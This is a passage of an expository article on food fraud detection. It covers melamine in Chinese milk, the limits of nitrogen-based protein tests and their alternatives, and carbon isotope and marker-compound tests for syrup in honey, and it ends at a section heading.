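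The government dismissed the mayor of Shijiazhuang, and the head of the national inspection agency, Li Changjiang, also lost his post. Li soon returned to public office as deputy head of an anti-pornography group, according to *Melamine in Chinese milk* (Nestle, 2010). (Marion Nestle is a nutrition scholar with no connection to the food company.) Police arrested Zhao Lianhai, who had organised the victims' parents to seek compensation.

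Even so, Nestle wrote her article because Chinese authorities had again found milk products contaminated with melamine, this time from Shanghai Panda Dairy, one of the 22 companies named in 2008. A Chinese newspaper reported, without identifying its sources, that people in the industry had known about Panda's contaminated products since April 2009, three months after the death sentences.

Melamine found in milk after the scandal can come from old stocks rather than new adulteration. In South Africa, farmers reportedly gave feed left over from the 2007 contamination to dairy cattle, and melamine was then found in local milk powder. Whatever the source of Panda's melamine, its reappearance suggests that harsh punishment alone did not keep contaminated ingredients off the market.

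### A weak test, a squeezed supply chain or a cover-up

This fraud depended on the nitrogen test, but dairies around the world relied on the same test without a comparable disaster. Within China, 87 of the 109 formula producers had no lots test positive for melamine, although they too had to show enough protein. Inspectors tested an average of fewer than five lots per producer and may have missed some contamination, but that can hardly explain a gap as wide as the one in Gansu.

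The supply chain explains more of the difference between companies. Annual milk consumption per person in China rose from 7 kilograms in 2000 to nearly 27 in 2007. Foreign brands dominated expensive formula, so Chinese companies competed mainly on price. The government also restricted price rises on milk products to control inflation, and dairies passed the price pressure on to farmers. Zhao and Lim argue that Sanlu was in an especially weak position because it relied on independent stations and larger rivals had begun buying milk in the same province.

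That argument fits the contamination figures, but Zhao and Lim wrote before any trial and relied heavily on press reports. They also do not directly compare dairies that bought from independent stations with those that had their own farms. The pet food case gives the argument some support, because the buyer there also depended on a chain of intermediaries it did not supervise. It also shows that the fraud does not require small farms.

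IRGC partly blames the fraud on strict nutrition rules introduced after 13 babies died in 2004. Those rules applied to formula manufacturers, but most of the evidence points to people who sold raw milk. The rules could have affected these sellers indirectly if dairies became stricter about protein, but IRGC gives no evidence that this happened.

Concealment helps explain why so many children fell ill, though not why anyone put melamine in milk. After Sanlu found melamine in June, parents went on buying its formula for about three months. Local officials had reason to protect the company because it provided jobs and tax revenue. IRGC also cites press reports of government orders to suppress bad news during the Olympics. Zhao and Lim consider it speculation that the public could have known sooner, but they too report that the propaganda department restricted coverage of food safety.

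No source estimates how many cases an earlier recall would have prevented, but long exposure increased the risk of stones, so three fewer months of feeding would probably have spared many children. The first known death came before Sanlu detected melamine, so the company's slowness in finding it matters as much as its later silence. Sanlu took about six months from the first complaints, whereas American chemists had needed 15 days in 2007, when nobody expected the contaminant. The pet food recall had already shown that melamine could be used to fake protein and was linked to kidney failure.

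## Protein testing after 2008

After the milk scandal, regulators set limits for melamine and laboratories began testing for it directly. Chemists also worked on tests that respond to protein but not to other sources of nitrogen. Testing for melamine was much easier to introduce and seems to have worked against melamine, but it does not detect other nitrogen compounds that could be added to raise the protein reading.

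### Limits for melamine and how laboratories find it

In 2010 Codex Alimentarius set a maximum of 1 milligram of melamine per kilogram in powdered infant formula and 2.5 in other food and animal feed. The committee's chair said the limits would help governments distinguish unavoidable traces from deliberate adulteration, according to WHO's *International experts limit melamine levels in food* (2010). The limits are not legally binding, but countries can use them to refuse imports. Two years later Codex added a limit of 0.15 milligrams per kilogram for liquid infant formula, according to UN News' *UN food standards body sets new regulations to help improve consumer health* (2012). Powdered formula at the 1 milligram limit contains roughly that concentration once mixed with water.

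National limits are much the same. Food Standards Australia New Zealand lists limits of 1 milligram per kilogram for infant formula in the United States, China, Canada and Hong Kong, and 2.5 for dairy foods in those four places and the EU. *Occurrence of Melamine and Cyanuric Acid in Milk, Baby Food* (Čalopek, Bilandžić and colleagues, 2025) reports that EU law now contains all three Codex figures. A supplier gains nothing by adding melamine within these limits, since 2.5 milligrams per kilogram adds only about 0.001 grams of crude protein per 100 grams of food.

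To enforce such limits, laboratories separate the substances in a sample by chromatography and identify melamine by mass spectrometry. Čalopek and colleagues added a known amount of melamine made with heavy carbon atoms to one gram of food. This melamine behaves like the ordinary kind but has a higher mass. They shook the sample with water and a solvent, removed the solids in a centrifuge and passed the liquid through a column, where melamine came out after 3.35 minutes. The spectrometer gave the molecules an electric charge, selected those with melamine's mass, broke them up and measured two characteristic fragments. The researchers calculated how much melamine the food contained by comparing the signals from the ordinary and heavy forms.

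This method can measure melamine down to 0.2 milligrams per kilogram, and each run takes less than eight minutes. But the instrument is expensive and needs skilled staff, and the preparation doesn't suit every food. Suchý, Straková and colleagues (*Toxicological risk of melamine and cyanuric acid in food and feed*, 2009) tried a similar solvent on rice and pea protein, but could not satisfactorily detect even melamine they had added themselves. A strong acid recovered about 70% of it.

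### How much melamine is in food now

Čalopek and colleagues bought 56 products in Zagreb shops in 2022 and 2023, and collected results from other countries. The table gives their own results and some of those from other countries.

| Country and year | Products | Share with melamine | Level, mg/kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa, 2015 | 138 food supplements | 47% | average 6.0 |
| Iran, 2018 | 69 infant formulas | 65% | average 0.73, maximum 3.63 |
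| Egypt, 2022 | 140 powdered dairy products | 30% to 83%, depending on the type | exact amounts not reported |
| Croatia, 2022–23 | 15 milks and 15 infant formulas | none measurable | below 0.2 |
| Croatia, 2022–23 | 26 whey protein supplements | 23% | 0.20 to 0.57 |
| Iran, 2024 | 40 infant formulas and milk powders | 65% of formulas, 80% of powders | 0.001 to 0.095 |

The share of products found to contain melamine depends heavily on how little of it a laboratory can measure. The Croatian laboratory would have reported no measurable melamine in any of the Iranian samples from 2024. The amounts are more informative. About one in seven of the Iranian formulas from 2018 exceeded the limit of 1 milligram per kilogram, but even in the worst of them, melamine contributed less than 0.002 grams of crude protein per 100 grams, too little to be a reason for adding it. The South African average is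 harder to interpret because it could include a few heavily adulterated products.

A study published in 2012 found far more, between 9 and 258 milligrams per kilogram, in infant formula collected in China and Saudi Arabia. Packaging can't plausibly explain that much, though old stock might. The more recent surveys are small and cover few countries, but they found nothing like the Sanlu formula. Čalopek and colleagues attribute the traces in Croatian supplements to background sources.

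### What a melamine test misses

A melamine test is targeted, meaning that it looks for a single named substance or marker. A spectrometer set to melamine's mass does not register urea or ammonium sulfate, however much the sample contains. Laboratories can test for more compounds. The FDA developed a method for six others, and *Development of a quantitative multi-compound method* (Frank, Bessaire and colleagues, 2017) described one for 14. But the draft US Pharmacopeia guidance named 41 possible adulterants, and a cheat could avoid detection by using any that the buyer's laboratory doesn't test for.

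Laboratories also stop testing for substances that no longer seem a threat. IFT's *Preventing the Adulteration of Food Protein*, by three US Pharmacopeia scientists, points out that buyers then move their testing budget elsewhere. A chemist described tests for urea in animal feed in 1959. Concern about urea in wheat later faded, perhaps because monitoring had worked, but urea turned up in wheat again in 1988.

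Testing for melamine can leave much of a product's nitrogen unexplained, as with the rice and pea protein from China that Suchý and colleagues analysed. The declared protein content was at least 60% for the rice product and 45% for the pea product, and both had high nitrogen readings. But only 10% of the nitrogen in the rice product and 3% in the pea product was in amino acids, compared with almost 60% in ordinary potato and soya protein. Even 60% is rather low, which suggests that the analysis missed some amino acids, but not nearly enough to explain the difference.

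The chemists found 3,200 milligrams of melamine per kilogram in the rice product and 3,420 in the pea product, with almost as much cyanuric acid in each. They blamed the excess nitrogen on these two chemicals, but by their own figures the two together would add about 2 percentage points of crude protein, or 3 after allowing for what the extraction missed. Most of the excess nitrogen must have come from something nobody identified. If the supplier had left out the melamine and cyanuric acid, both products would have passed a test for them and still shown nearly as much protein.

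### Measuring protein more directly

IFT recommends testing for what should be in an ingredient instead of what should not. Most routine methods can't distinguish 99.91% purity from 100%, so they would miss an unknown substance present at 900 parts per million. According to the article, however, profitable adulteration usually takes much more. Halving the cost of wheat gluten, for example, would take about 10% melamine.

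A supplier who replaces a fifth of the milk with water can restore the crude protein reading by adding about 0.16 grams of melamine per 100 grams. That amount would be hard to notice as an impurity. But the water lowers the true protein from about 3.1 grams per 100 grams to 2.5, and a test that measures true protein shows the loss whatever the supplier added to hide it.

One such test precipitates the protein with acid and subtracts the nitrogen left in the liquid from the total. *A non-protein nitrogen index for discriminating raw milk protein adulteration* (2015) compared non-protein nitrogen with crude protein nitrogen in raw milk and in milk with added ammonium salts, urea, melamine or whey powder. Every adulterated sample fell outside the paper's range for raw milk. The test needs no new equipment, but each Kjeldahl analysis takes several hours. A cheap added protein that clumps in the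 acid would still be counted as milk protein.

Dye binding is faster. An analyst adds a dye that attaches to protein and measures the change in colour, which takes minutes and needs only simple equipment. Urea and melamine have little effect on it. But proteins differ in how much dye they take up. The dye in the widely used Bradford test binds mainly to the amino acid arginine. *Amino Acid Fingerprinting of Authentic Nonfat Dry Milk and Skim Milk Powder* (Bhandari, Gallegos-Peretz and colleagues, 2022) reports that arginine's share is more than two and a half times as high in soy, pea and rice protein as in milk powder. A small amount of plant protein might therefore be measured as a larger amount of milk protein. IFT considers the Bradford test promising but in need of further evaluation.

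Infrared spectroscopy measures which wavelengths a sample absorbs, and a statistical model uses the pattern to estimate the sample's composition. Dairies already use it because it is quick and cheap enough for large numbers of samples, but it is not very sensitive to small amounts of additive. *Comparison of Multiple NIR Spectrometers for Detecting Low-Concentration Nitrogen-Based Adulteration* tested 819 mixtures of protein powder with melamine, urea, taurine or glycine, and the best instrument could detect melamine and urea down to about 0.1%. That is 400 times the legal limit for melamine in most food, and as much as the median Sanlu sample contained. Pintilii and colleagues reached a detection limit of 0.14% in rice flour, enough additive to raise the flour's apparent protein by about half a percentage point. The model is also built from known samples, so its estimates may be wrong for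 an additive that was not among them.

Amino acid analysis comes closest to measuring protein itself. Bhandari and colleagues used a microwave to split the protein with acid in only 15 minutes, and chromatography took about ten more. A seller can still inflate the result by adding free amino acids, because after the acid treatment they can't be distinguished from those that came from protein. Measuring the free amino acids before adding the acid solves this problem but requires another analysis.

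### Amino acid fingerprints of milk powder

Even when the protein total is accurate, the protein may not all come from milk. Amino acids can help reveal this, because their proportions differ between soy, wheat and milk proteins. A fingerprint test compares a sample's whole profile with those of genuine samples, an approach that honey laboratories also use.

In the study by Bhandari and colleagues, four American laboratories and one in China analysed 39 authentic milk powders, 30 of them from the United States. They made 274 analyses and calculated the normal range for each of 15 amino acids. They then added eight possible adulterants, one at a time and at three or four levels, to one American powder and compared the mixtures with the unadulterated powder.

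A buyer doesn't have an unadulterated sample of the same powder, so he can only compare the powder he is checking with the range for authentic powders. The last column of the table makes this comparison using the average result for each mixture.

| Adulterant | Amounts added, % | Differed from the same powder | Outside the authentic range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pea protein | 0.25 to 2 | at 2% | at 2% |
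| Soy protein | 0.25 to 2 | at 1%, but not 2% | at 1%, but not 2% |
| Rice protein | 0.25 to 2 | at 2% | never |
| Hydrolysed wheat protein | 0.25 to 2 | never | never |
| Whey protein | 0.3 to 3 | at 1.5% and 3% | never |
| Fish gelatin | 0.15 to 0.6 | at 0.3% and 0.6% | at 0.6% |
| Arginine | 0.01 to 0.5 | at 0.1% and 0.5% | at 0.5% |
| Melamine | 0.03 to 0.16 | never | never |

The soy result is doubtful because twice as much soy had no detectable effect. A statistical model using all the amino acids together classified only 55% of samples correctly. The test did better on gelatin because gelatin contains hydroxyproline, an amino acid that the laboratories found in none of the authentic powders. Its presence is therefore a sign that someone added something foreign.

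Wheat protein went undetected even though its amino acid profile is very different from milk's. Adding 2% raised the share of glycine by only about 3%, while results for authentic powders typically varied by about 8%. Larger amounts should be easier to detect, and a seller might need them to make much money, but the study did not test them.

Melamine went undetected because it is not an amino acid. The laboratories disagreed about the absolute amounts of amino acids, so the researchers converted them to percentages of the total. This made the results more consistent but left out the comparison between total amino acids and crude protein, which could reveal melamine. The researchers mention this comparison but did not make it. It would have been difficult at these levels because the largest dose of melamine raises crude protein by about 2%, while repeated measurements of total amino acids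 varied by about 4% when they tested their method on casein, a milk protein.

### Other nitrogen compounds in milk and protein powder

The most specific evidence of newer adulterants comes from sports nutrition. *Focus on the Protein Fraction of Sports Nutrition Supplements* describes a powder that contained 2.6% free glycine not listed on the label, and whose amino acids added up to only 65% of its measured protein. The researchers suspected another nitrogen-rich compound, such as urea, but did not identify one. The undeclared glycine is firmer evidence than the protein gap, much of which may be ordinary loss. Acid treatment always loses some amino acids, and in an earlier study of whey protein the amino acid total was 25% below the Kjeldahl figure.

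In a nitrogen test, one gram of glycine registers as about 1.2 grams of crude protein, one gram of taurine as 0.7 and one gram of creatine as 2.0. All three raise the result much less than melamine does, but they aren't poisonous at such levels, so no illness would reveal them. Manufacturers also have legitimate reasons to use them. A consultant quoted by Nutritional Outlook said that taurine and creatine are common in protein formulas, and that some companies inflate their protein figures without realising it because they rely on a nitrogen test. New Hope Network's *Spiking*, written by a testing laboratory, describes a general shift from melamine to cheap, bland, non-toxic compounds. The laboratory hears from many worried clients, but it also sells the tests, and its account doesn't establish how common the practice is.

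The evidence for milk is weaker. Momtaz, Bubli and Khan (2023), in *Mechanisms and Health Aspects of Food Adulteration*, list a 2012 incident involving milk with detergent, fat and urea. They also note that sellers add urea to make milk keep longer, so it may not have been added to raise the protein reading. For *Prevalence of Milk Fraud in the Chinese Market*, researchers added ammonium salts and dicyandiamide, another nitrogen-rich chemical, to milk so that they could learn to recognise them. Testers choose such chemicals because they worry about them, but adulterators may not use them.

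Hydrolysed leather protein belongs in the same category. Chinese authorities named it as a possible milk adulterant after the scandal, but their warning does not confirm that anyone used it. Leather consists largely of collagen, the protein from which gelatin is made, so testing for hydroxyproline should detect it too. A method that measures only nitrogen would not distinguish it from milk protein.

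### Why laboratories still measure nitrogen

Total nitrogen remains the standard measure of protein. BIPM, the international measurement bureau, lists the European Commission, the US Department of Agriculture, ISO and the International Dairy Federation among the bodies that recommend Kjeldahl as the reference method. Chemists know the weakness of this approach. *Total Protein Methods and Their Potential Utility* (Moore, DeVries and colleagues, 2010) reviewed the alternatives and described both nitrogen methods as widely accepted but unselective.

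Nitrogen tests still have the advantage in speed and cost. The Dumas method takes three or four minutes per sample, according to *Methods for Testing the Quality Attributes of Plant-Based Foods*. The world produces at least 400 million tonnes of food protein a year, according to IFT, and chemists have to validate any replacement test for each kind of food. Fingerprint tests also need a library of authentic samples from around the world and instruments that give comparable results.

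Trade rules are the other obstacle to replacing the standard test. Markus Lipp, then director of food standards at the US Pharmacopeia, said in AOCS's *Melamine analysis at the forefront* that all national and international regulations on protein in trade refer to specific methods, generally Kjeldahl. Many parties would have to cooperate to change them. If one dairy switched to measuring true protein, it would report about 6% less protein for the same genuine milk than a competitor using the standard test.

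## Carbon isotope tests for honey and the switch to other syrups

Dairies still estimate protein by measuring nitrogen, but honey laboratories have changed their main purity test several times since 1978. These laboratories must detect sugar syrup in a food that is mostly sugar. The tests they have used longest measure carbon isotopes, which indicate what kind of plant the sugar came from.

### What the law calls honey

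The European Union's *Council Directive 2001/110/EC of 20 December 2001 relating to honey* defines honey as the natural sweet substance that honey bees make from nectar, plant secretions or the excretions of plant-sucking insects. The bees must collect these materials, combine them with substances of their own, dry them and leave them to ripen in the comb. Ždiniaková, Lörchner and colleagues (2023) explain in *EU Coordinated action to deter certain fraudulent practices in the honey sector* that the directive also forbids adding anything except other honey.

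This definition describes how honey is made, but a laboratory can only measure what is in the jar. Sugars make up around 80% of honey, and most of them are fructose and glucose, according to *Detection of Honey Adulteration by Liquid Chromatography—High-Resolution Mass Spectrometry* (2025). Manufacturers can produce both from starch or table sugar with acids or enzymes, and these molecules are chemically identical to those from nectar.

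The proportions of the sugars don't reliably reveal added syrup either, because they vary widely in genuine honey. *Improved detection of honey adulteration by measuring differences between 13C/12C stable carbon isotope ratios* (Elflein and Raezke, 2008) covers 451 authentic honeys from 25 countries, which contained between 0.92 and 1.82 times as much fructose as glucose. A seller who uses a suitable syrup can easily stay within that range. Ždiniaková and colleagues say that such honey will usually meet the directive's limits on composition, even though adding the syrup was illegal.

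Syrup is also much cheaper than honey. In 2021 honey imported into the EU cost an average of €2.32 a kilogram, excluding New Zealand honey, while rice syrup cost €0.40 to €0.60. A seller who replaced a fifth of a 20-tonne shipment with syrup at €0.50 would save about €7,000, or 16% of the shipment's value. The average price probably understates the cost of genuine honey, since it includes any imports that already contained syrup.

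Beekeepers can break the rules by feeding syrup to their bees while nectar is plentiful, even if they mix nothing into the honey. The bees store the syrup in the comb as they would nectar.

### Two kinds of photosynthesis

About 1% of carbon atoms are carbon-13, which is slightly heavier than the usual carbon-12. Chemists express the ratio of the two as δ13C, in parts per thousand relative to a standard:

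δ13C = 1,000 × (ratio in sample − ratio in standard) / ratio in standard

A sample at −25 therefore has 2.5% less carbon-13, relative to carbon-12, than the standard.

Most plants use an enzyme called Rubisco to capture carbon dioxide from the air. Rubisco reacts a little more slowly with the heavier form of carbon, carbon-13, so the sugar in these plants contains less of it than the air does. These C3 plants include rice, wheat, sugar beet and most of the flowers that bees visit. C4 plants, such as maize and sugar cane, first capture carbon dioxide with a different enzyme, then release it near Rubisco in cells from which little can escape. Rubisco uses nearly all of this carbon, heavy or light, so the sugar in C4 plants contains more carbon-13 than the sugar in C3 plants.

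(A third group, which includes agave and pineapple, generally uses the C4 pathway but can also use the C3 one, according to the Knowledge Centre for Food Fraud and Quality's *Methods for verifying honey authenticity*, a guide from the European Commission.)

The table gives typical values listed by Elflein and Raezke, together with the range they measured in genuine honey.

| Source of carbon | Photosynthesis | δ13C, parts per thousand |
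|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide in air | | −7 to −9 |
| High-fructose maize syrup | C4 | −9.5 to −9.8 |
| Cane sugar | C4 | −10.3 to −12.2 |
| Genuine honey, 451 samples | mostly C3 | −23.0 to −27.3 |
| Wheat | C3 | −23.5 to −26.5 |
| Beet sugar | C3 | −24.3 to −26.4 |
| Rice syrup | C3 | −26.1 to −27.4 |

Maize and cane sugars have carbon isotope ratios far from honey's, but the ranges for wheat, beet and rice lie almost entirely within honey's range. A carbon isotope test is therefore a proxy for whether bees made the honey from nectar, and it works as long as sellers adulterate it with maize or cane sugars.

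To measure δ13C, an analyst burns a little honey and passes the carbon dioxide into a mass spectrometer, which measures the ratio of carbon-13 to carbon-12. Kerkvliet and Meijer (2000) describe this procedure and give a value of about −10 for pure maize and cane sugar.

### Comparing honey with its own protein

The first isotope test, introduced in 1978, measured only the whole honey. Laboratories accepted honey with values between −27.5 and −23.5. For values between −23.5 and −21.5, they needed a second kind of test to decide (White and Winters, 1989, *Honey protein as internal standard for stable carbon isotope ratio detection*).

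Because honey's carbon isotope ratio varies naturally, sellers could add some maize syrup and still pass the test. A seller can add about 12% to a honey that starts at −25.4 before the blend reaches the old limit of −23.5, and more than 20% to one that starts at −27.3. White (1998), in *Stable Carbon-Isotope Ratio Analysis of Honey*, examined 98 honeys that reached the United States between 1994 and 1997 and were within that limit. A more sensitive test showed that 43% of them were adulterated, though the proportion may be high because the samples had attracted suspicion.

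That more sensitive test compares the δ13C of each honey with that of its own protein. Genuine honey contains a little protein, much of it from pollen, with nearly the same δ13C as the sugars. Sugar syrup contains hardly any protein, so adding maize syrup changes the δ13C of the whole honey but not that of the protein, which stays close to the original honey's value. Chemists call the protein an internal standard because it comes from the same sample they are testing.

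The analyst separates the protein from some of the honey, burns it and the whole honey separately, and measures both on the same instrument. A formula turns the difference into an estimate of how much C4 sugar the honey contains:

apparent C4 sugar (%) = 100 × (δ13C of protein − δ13C of honey) / (δ13C of protein + 9.7)

The 9.7 comes from maize syrup, which has a δ13C of about −9.7. The denominator is the difference between the protein and pure maize syrup, and the numerator is how far the honey has shifted from the protein towards the syrup. Laboratories generally treat a result of 7% or more as evidence of adulteration. For a honey with protein at −25.4, that means the δ13C of the whole honey is at least 1.1 parts per thousand higher than that of its protein.

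A lower threshold would reject genuine honey. The readings for the 451 authentic honeys averaged 0.3% but went as high as 5.7%. Nectar and protein can differ a little because the bees may collect nectar and pollen from different plants, as *The Validity of Protein in Australian Honey as an Internal Standard* points out.

This comparison has two easily confused method numbers at AOAC International. An FDA import alert refers to method 991.41, while AOAC International's *C-4 Plant Sugars in Honey* (2023) gives 998.12, which the association first adopted in 1998 and revised in 2013. Both methods compare honey with its protein, and the later one appears to be an updated version rather than a different test. Ždiniaková and colleagues use 991.41 in their results and 998.12 in their description of how they measured the protein. In the same year as the revision, Rogers (2013) reported a ten-laboratory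 trial of filtering or spinning out solid particles before separating the protein, in response to false alarms in manuka honey from New Zealand.

### Two blends with a fifth of syrup

Suppose a genuine honey and its protein both have a δ13C of −25.4, and a seller replaces 20% of the honey with syrup. The blend's δ13C is approximately the average of the honey's and the syrup's values, weighted by the amount of each, because honey and syrup contain about the same proportion of carbon.

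| | Maize syrup at −9.7 | Beet or rice syrup at −26 |
|---|---|---|
| From the honey, 80% of −25.4 | −20.3 | −20.3 |
| From the syrup, 20% of its value | −1.9 | −5.2 |
| Whole blend | −22.3 | −25.5 |
| Protein | −25.4 | −25.4 |
| Apparent C4 sugar | 20% | about zero |
| Result at a 7% threshold | fail | pass |

The reading for the maize blend is correct because the seller's syrup has the carbon isotope value the formula assumes, −9.7. Beet or rice syrup shifts the blend's value slightly in the opposite direction, so the formula gives −0.8%, which a laboratory would report as zero. If the seller replaced 40% of the honey instead of 20%, the result would be −1.5%. No lower threshold could catch this syrup, just as a stricter protein minimum does not catch melamine.

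### The switch to C3 syrups

According to Elflein and Raezke, adulteration with C4 syrup had fallen to a low and steady level by 2008, while adulteration with syrups from plants such as beet and rice was increasing. They based this on their experience testing honey at a German laboratory, not on a random survey.

The laboratory also tested 684 honeys that already looked suspicious because they had given unusual results in other tests or barely met the legal requirements. The comparison with protein detected adulteration in 3% of them (about 20 samples), and a new method detected it in 34% (about 230). Because the laboratory chose samples it suspected, these percentages are a poor guide to how common adulteration is in honey generally. The new method also detects smaller amounts of C4 syrup, so not all of the additional detections are due to C3 syrup.

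When EU countries sampled imported honey in 2021 and 2022, the C4 test was no longer effective at detecting suspicious samples. Ždiniaková and colleagues concluded that sellers had replaced maize and cane syrups mostly with syrups made from rice, wheat or beet.

The carbon isotope test was probably a major reason adulterators switched syrups, because honey diluted with rice syrup passes it with nothing else added. Syrup makers still sold a pure, high-fructose C4 syrup in 2008, so it was available to adulterators. Price and local supply may also have mattered, and Elflein and Raezke note that rice syrup turned up mainly in Chinese honey. None of these studies compares the costs of the different syrups over time.

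Some commercial syrups contained sugars from both kinds of plant. Elflein and Raezke obtained one with a δ13C of −19.8, between the values for honey and maize syrup, and added it to a genuine acacia honey in known amounts. They tested the mixtures by comparing the δ13C of the honey with that of its protein, and by their new method, which measures each sugar separately.

| Mixed syrup added | Apparent C4 sugar | C4 test | Separate-sugar test |
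|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | pass | pass |
| 5% | 0% | pass | pass |
| 10% | 1.4% | pass | fail |
| 20% | 5.5% | pass | fail |
| 50% | 13.7% | fail | fail |

They estimated that the C4 test would detect this syrup only above about 27%. Even when a honey failed, the reading would greatly understate how much syrup it contained, because the formula assumes that all the added sugar is at −9.7. A buyer who took the 13.7% literally would think about a seventh of the product was syrup when it was half. The experiment doesn't show why the manufacturer had combined the two sugars, and the syrup may have had legal uses.

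### Measuring each sugar separately

Whole-honey analysis gives one average isotope ratio for all the sugars, which can look normal even when the ratios of individual sugars do not. Elflein and Raezke therefore separated the sugars before measuring their isotopes.

They diluted the honey with water, filtered it and pumped it through a column that released the sugars at different times. Fructose and glucose came out separately, while disaccharides (two linked simple sugars) and trisaccharides (three) each came out as a group. A reagent then converted each fraction into carbon dioxide, which helium carried into the mass spectrometer. The column ran on pure water because the usual mixture for separating sugars contains acetonitrile, a solvent whose carbon would spoil the isotope measurement. Each run took about 45 minutes, compared with eight for whole honey or protein.

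In genuine honey, the sugars have similar carbon isotope ratios. Fructose and glucose differed by no more than 1.0 part per thousand in any of the 451 samples, and no two of the measured values, including the protein's, differed by more than 2.1. Elflein and Raezke proposed these figures as limits. Each limit is three times the corresponding standard deviation (0.3 and 0.7), with the one for fructose and glucose rounded up slightly. The limits also held for blends of two very different genuine honeys, which matters because most packed honey is a blend.

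An earlier study of 54 honeys had found a maximum difference between fructose and glucose of 0.5. Elflein and Raezke tested 451 honeys and found a maximum twice as large. If laboratories had adopted the earlier figure as their limit, they would have rejected some of the honeys that Elflein and Raezke considered genuine. The newer limits have a similar weakness, because the same 451 honeys were used both to set them and to show that genuine honey passes.

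Sugars from another source can make the isotope values of fructose and glucose differ abnormally while the honey's average stays normal. The laboratory tested one adulterated honey on 79 days as a check on its equipment. The C4 reading averaged 4.5%, which is a pass, but fructose averaged −23.4 and glucose −26.0. That difference of 2.6 is far larger than in any of the genuine samples.

The less abundant sugars can show adulteration even more clearly. In the genuine honeys, disaccharides averaged about 7% of the sugars and trisaccharides about 2%, so a syrup that contains these sugars can change these groups a great deal. In one commercial honey with an apparent C4 sugar content of 5.4%, the disaccharides had a value of −17.3. If the honey's own disaccharides had about the same value as its protein, roughly half of the total must have come from maize or cane.

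### Why C3 syrup is still harder to catch

Separating the sugars lowers the detection limit for C4 syrup from about 7% to about 1%, but the limit for C3 syrup is about 10%. At 2021 prices, replacing 10% of a honey with rice syrup would still save nearly 8% of the honey's value.

C3 syrups are hard to detect this way because their carbon isotope values are close to honey's. Maize syrup at −9.7 differs by 15.7 from a honey at −25.4, but rice syrup at −27.4, the lowest value in the table of sources, differs by only 2.0. Even if a seller replaced nearly all the sugar in that honey with this rice syrup, the sugars would differ from the protein by no more than 2.0, just inside the limit of 2.1. Measuring the sugars separately helps only if the syrup disturbs the pattern of their values in some other way.

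The protein comparison gave a C4 reading of zero for one suspicious honey. But its fructose had a carbon isotope value of −27.4 and its trisaccharides −24.3, a difference of 3.1. It also contained longer sugar chains that were absent from genuine honey, and their value of −26.7 pointed to a C3 source. Elflein and Raezke then added about 11% rice syrup to an authentic honey and got the same pattern. Part of the evidence was residue from breaking down starch, which a manufacturer might remove by purifying the syrup further.

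Laboratories also have to allow for measurement error. Ždiniaková and colleagues raised the limit for fructose and glucose from 1.0 to 1.33, and the others from 2.1 to between 2.49 and 2.68, depending on the pair. The higher limits protect honest sellers from false alarms but let slightly more syrup through.

Even so, the method remains useful alongside newer tests. *Detection of Honey Adulteration by Liquid Chromatography—High-Resolution Mass Spectrometry* reports that isotope analysis flagged some of the EU samples in which a search for marker compounds had found nothing suspicious.

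### A European standard after sixteen years

Many laboratories were already using separate-sugar analysis on honey before it got a European standard in November 2024. *Food authenticity* (2024), from the European Committee for Standardization (CEN), explains that the method had not been through a trial across several laboratories, which CEN required before it could write a standard. The International Organisation of Vine and Wine had already tested a similar method for wine across laboratories and endorsed it in 2017.

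Because of the delay, an authority that wanted to act against an importer might have had to test the honey again. The European Commission's laboratory, which analysed the 2021–22 imports, had warned that its methods were outside the scope of its accreditation.

CEN approved the new standard, EN 17958, in June 2024 and required its national members to adopt it by May 2025. The standard describes how to separate the sugars, calibrate the instrument and calculate the results, and it includes data on how closely different laboratories' results agreed. But it leaves much of the equipment setup to the analyst, since instruments differ.

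The standard also does not define what counts as genuine honey. DIN, the German standards institute, says the document does not cover judging compliance. According to the summary from CEN (2024), laboratories are supposed to compare their results with guidance values that experts have agreed in advance. Two laboratories could follow the standard, obtain the same isotope ratios and reach opposite verdicts because they used different limits. CEN-CENELEC's *Food and Agriculture*, which sets out the standards bodies' plans for 2026, includes an approved proposal for a protocol on collecting reference samples of honey. Better reference samples would help experts set limits that more genuine honeys pass.

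India's food regulator, the FSSAI, has also made the method official. Its *Manual of Honey and Other bee Hive Products* (2024) combines the C4 test, the comparisons between separate sugars and a check for foreign sugar chains in a single procedure.

Isotope analysis cannot detect a syrup whose sugars all have the same isotope ratios as the honey. Such syrups are already on the market, according to the Knowledge Centre for Food Fraud and Quality.

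## Marker compounds, fingerprint tests and syrups sold to pass them

A syrup with the same carbon isotope ratios as honey can still contain traces of the manufacturing process. Honey laboratories therefore look for markers, which are compounds that form or remain when manufacturers turn rice, maize or beet into syrup. Honey should contain at most tiny amounts of them.

### What each marker suggests

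The Knowledge Centre for Food Fraud and Quality lists about ten markers, including these:

| Marker | Where it comes from | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| AFGP (2-acetylfuran-3-glucopyranoside) | Rice syrup | Rice syrup |
| Mannose, a simple sugar | Starch syrups, resin-treated honey and some plants | Starch syrup, or honey that someone has stripped with resins |
| Difructose anhydride III | Two fructose molecules that join when sugar is heated | High-fructose maize syrup, or table sugar split into glucose and fructose |
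| Chains of six or more sugar units | Starch that enzymes did not fully break down | Starch syrup |
| Ectoine | Industrial enzyme preparations | Syrup made with those enzymes |
| 3-Methoxytyramine | Sugar beet | Beet syrup |

AFGP is the most specific of these, because chemists have found it in rice syrup but so far never in honey. Mannose suggests added syrup only above a certain level. Experts at a European Commission meeting agreed that 0.02 to 0.04 grams per 100 grams was a suitable limit for most blossom honeys, though a few kinds may naturally contain more.

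Ectoine in honey is an indirect sign of foreign enzymes. Syrup makers use an enzyme to turn glucose into fructose, and the enzyme preparations they buy can contain ectoine, which keeps the enzyme active. But chemists have also found ectoine in South American bee feeds made from soybean and jatobá flour, so it might reach honey without any syrup.

*Detection of Honey Adulteration by Liquid Chromatography—High-Resolution Mass Spectrometry* describes how the European Commission's laboratory looked for four of these markers in honey imported in 2021–22. The chemists used chromatography and mass spectrometry, which laboratories also use to find melamine. Mannose has the same mass as glucose, so the chemists could tell them apart only by how long each took to leave the column. The spectrometer detects sugars only when they carry a metal ion. The chemists used caesium, which is heavy enough to move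 the sugars' signals away from background noise. To check the instrument, they ran honey with the markers added after every tenth sample.

One marker was enough to make a consignment suspicious. Mannose and long sugar chains were the most common markers. Of the suspicious samples, 44% contained at least two markers, so more than half seem to have been flagged because of only one.

### Why a purer syrup passes

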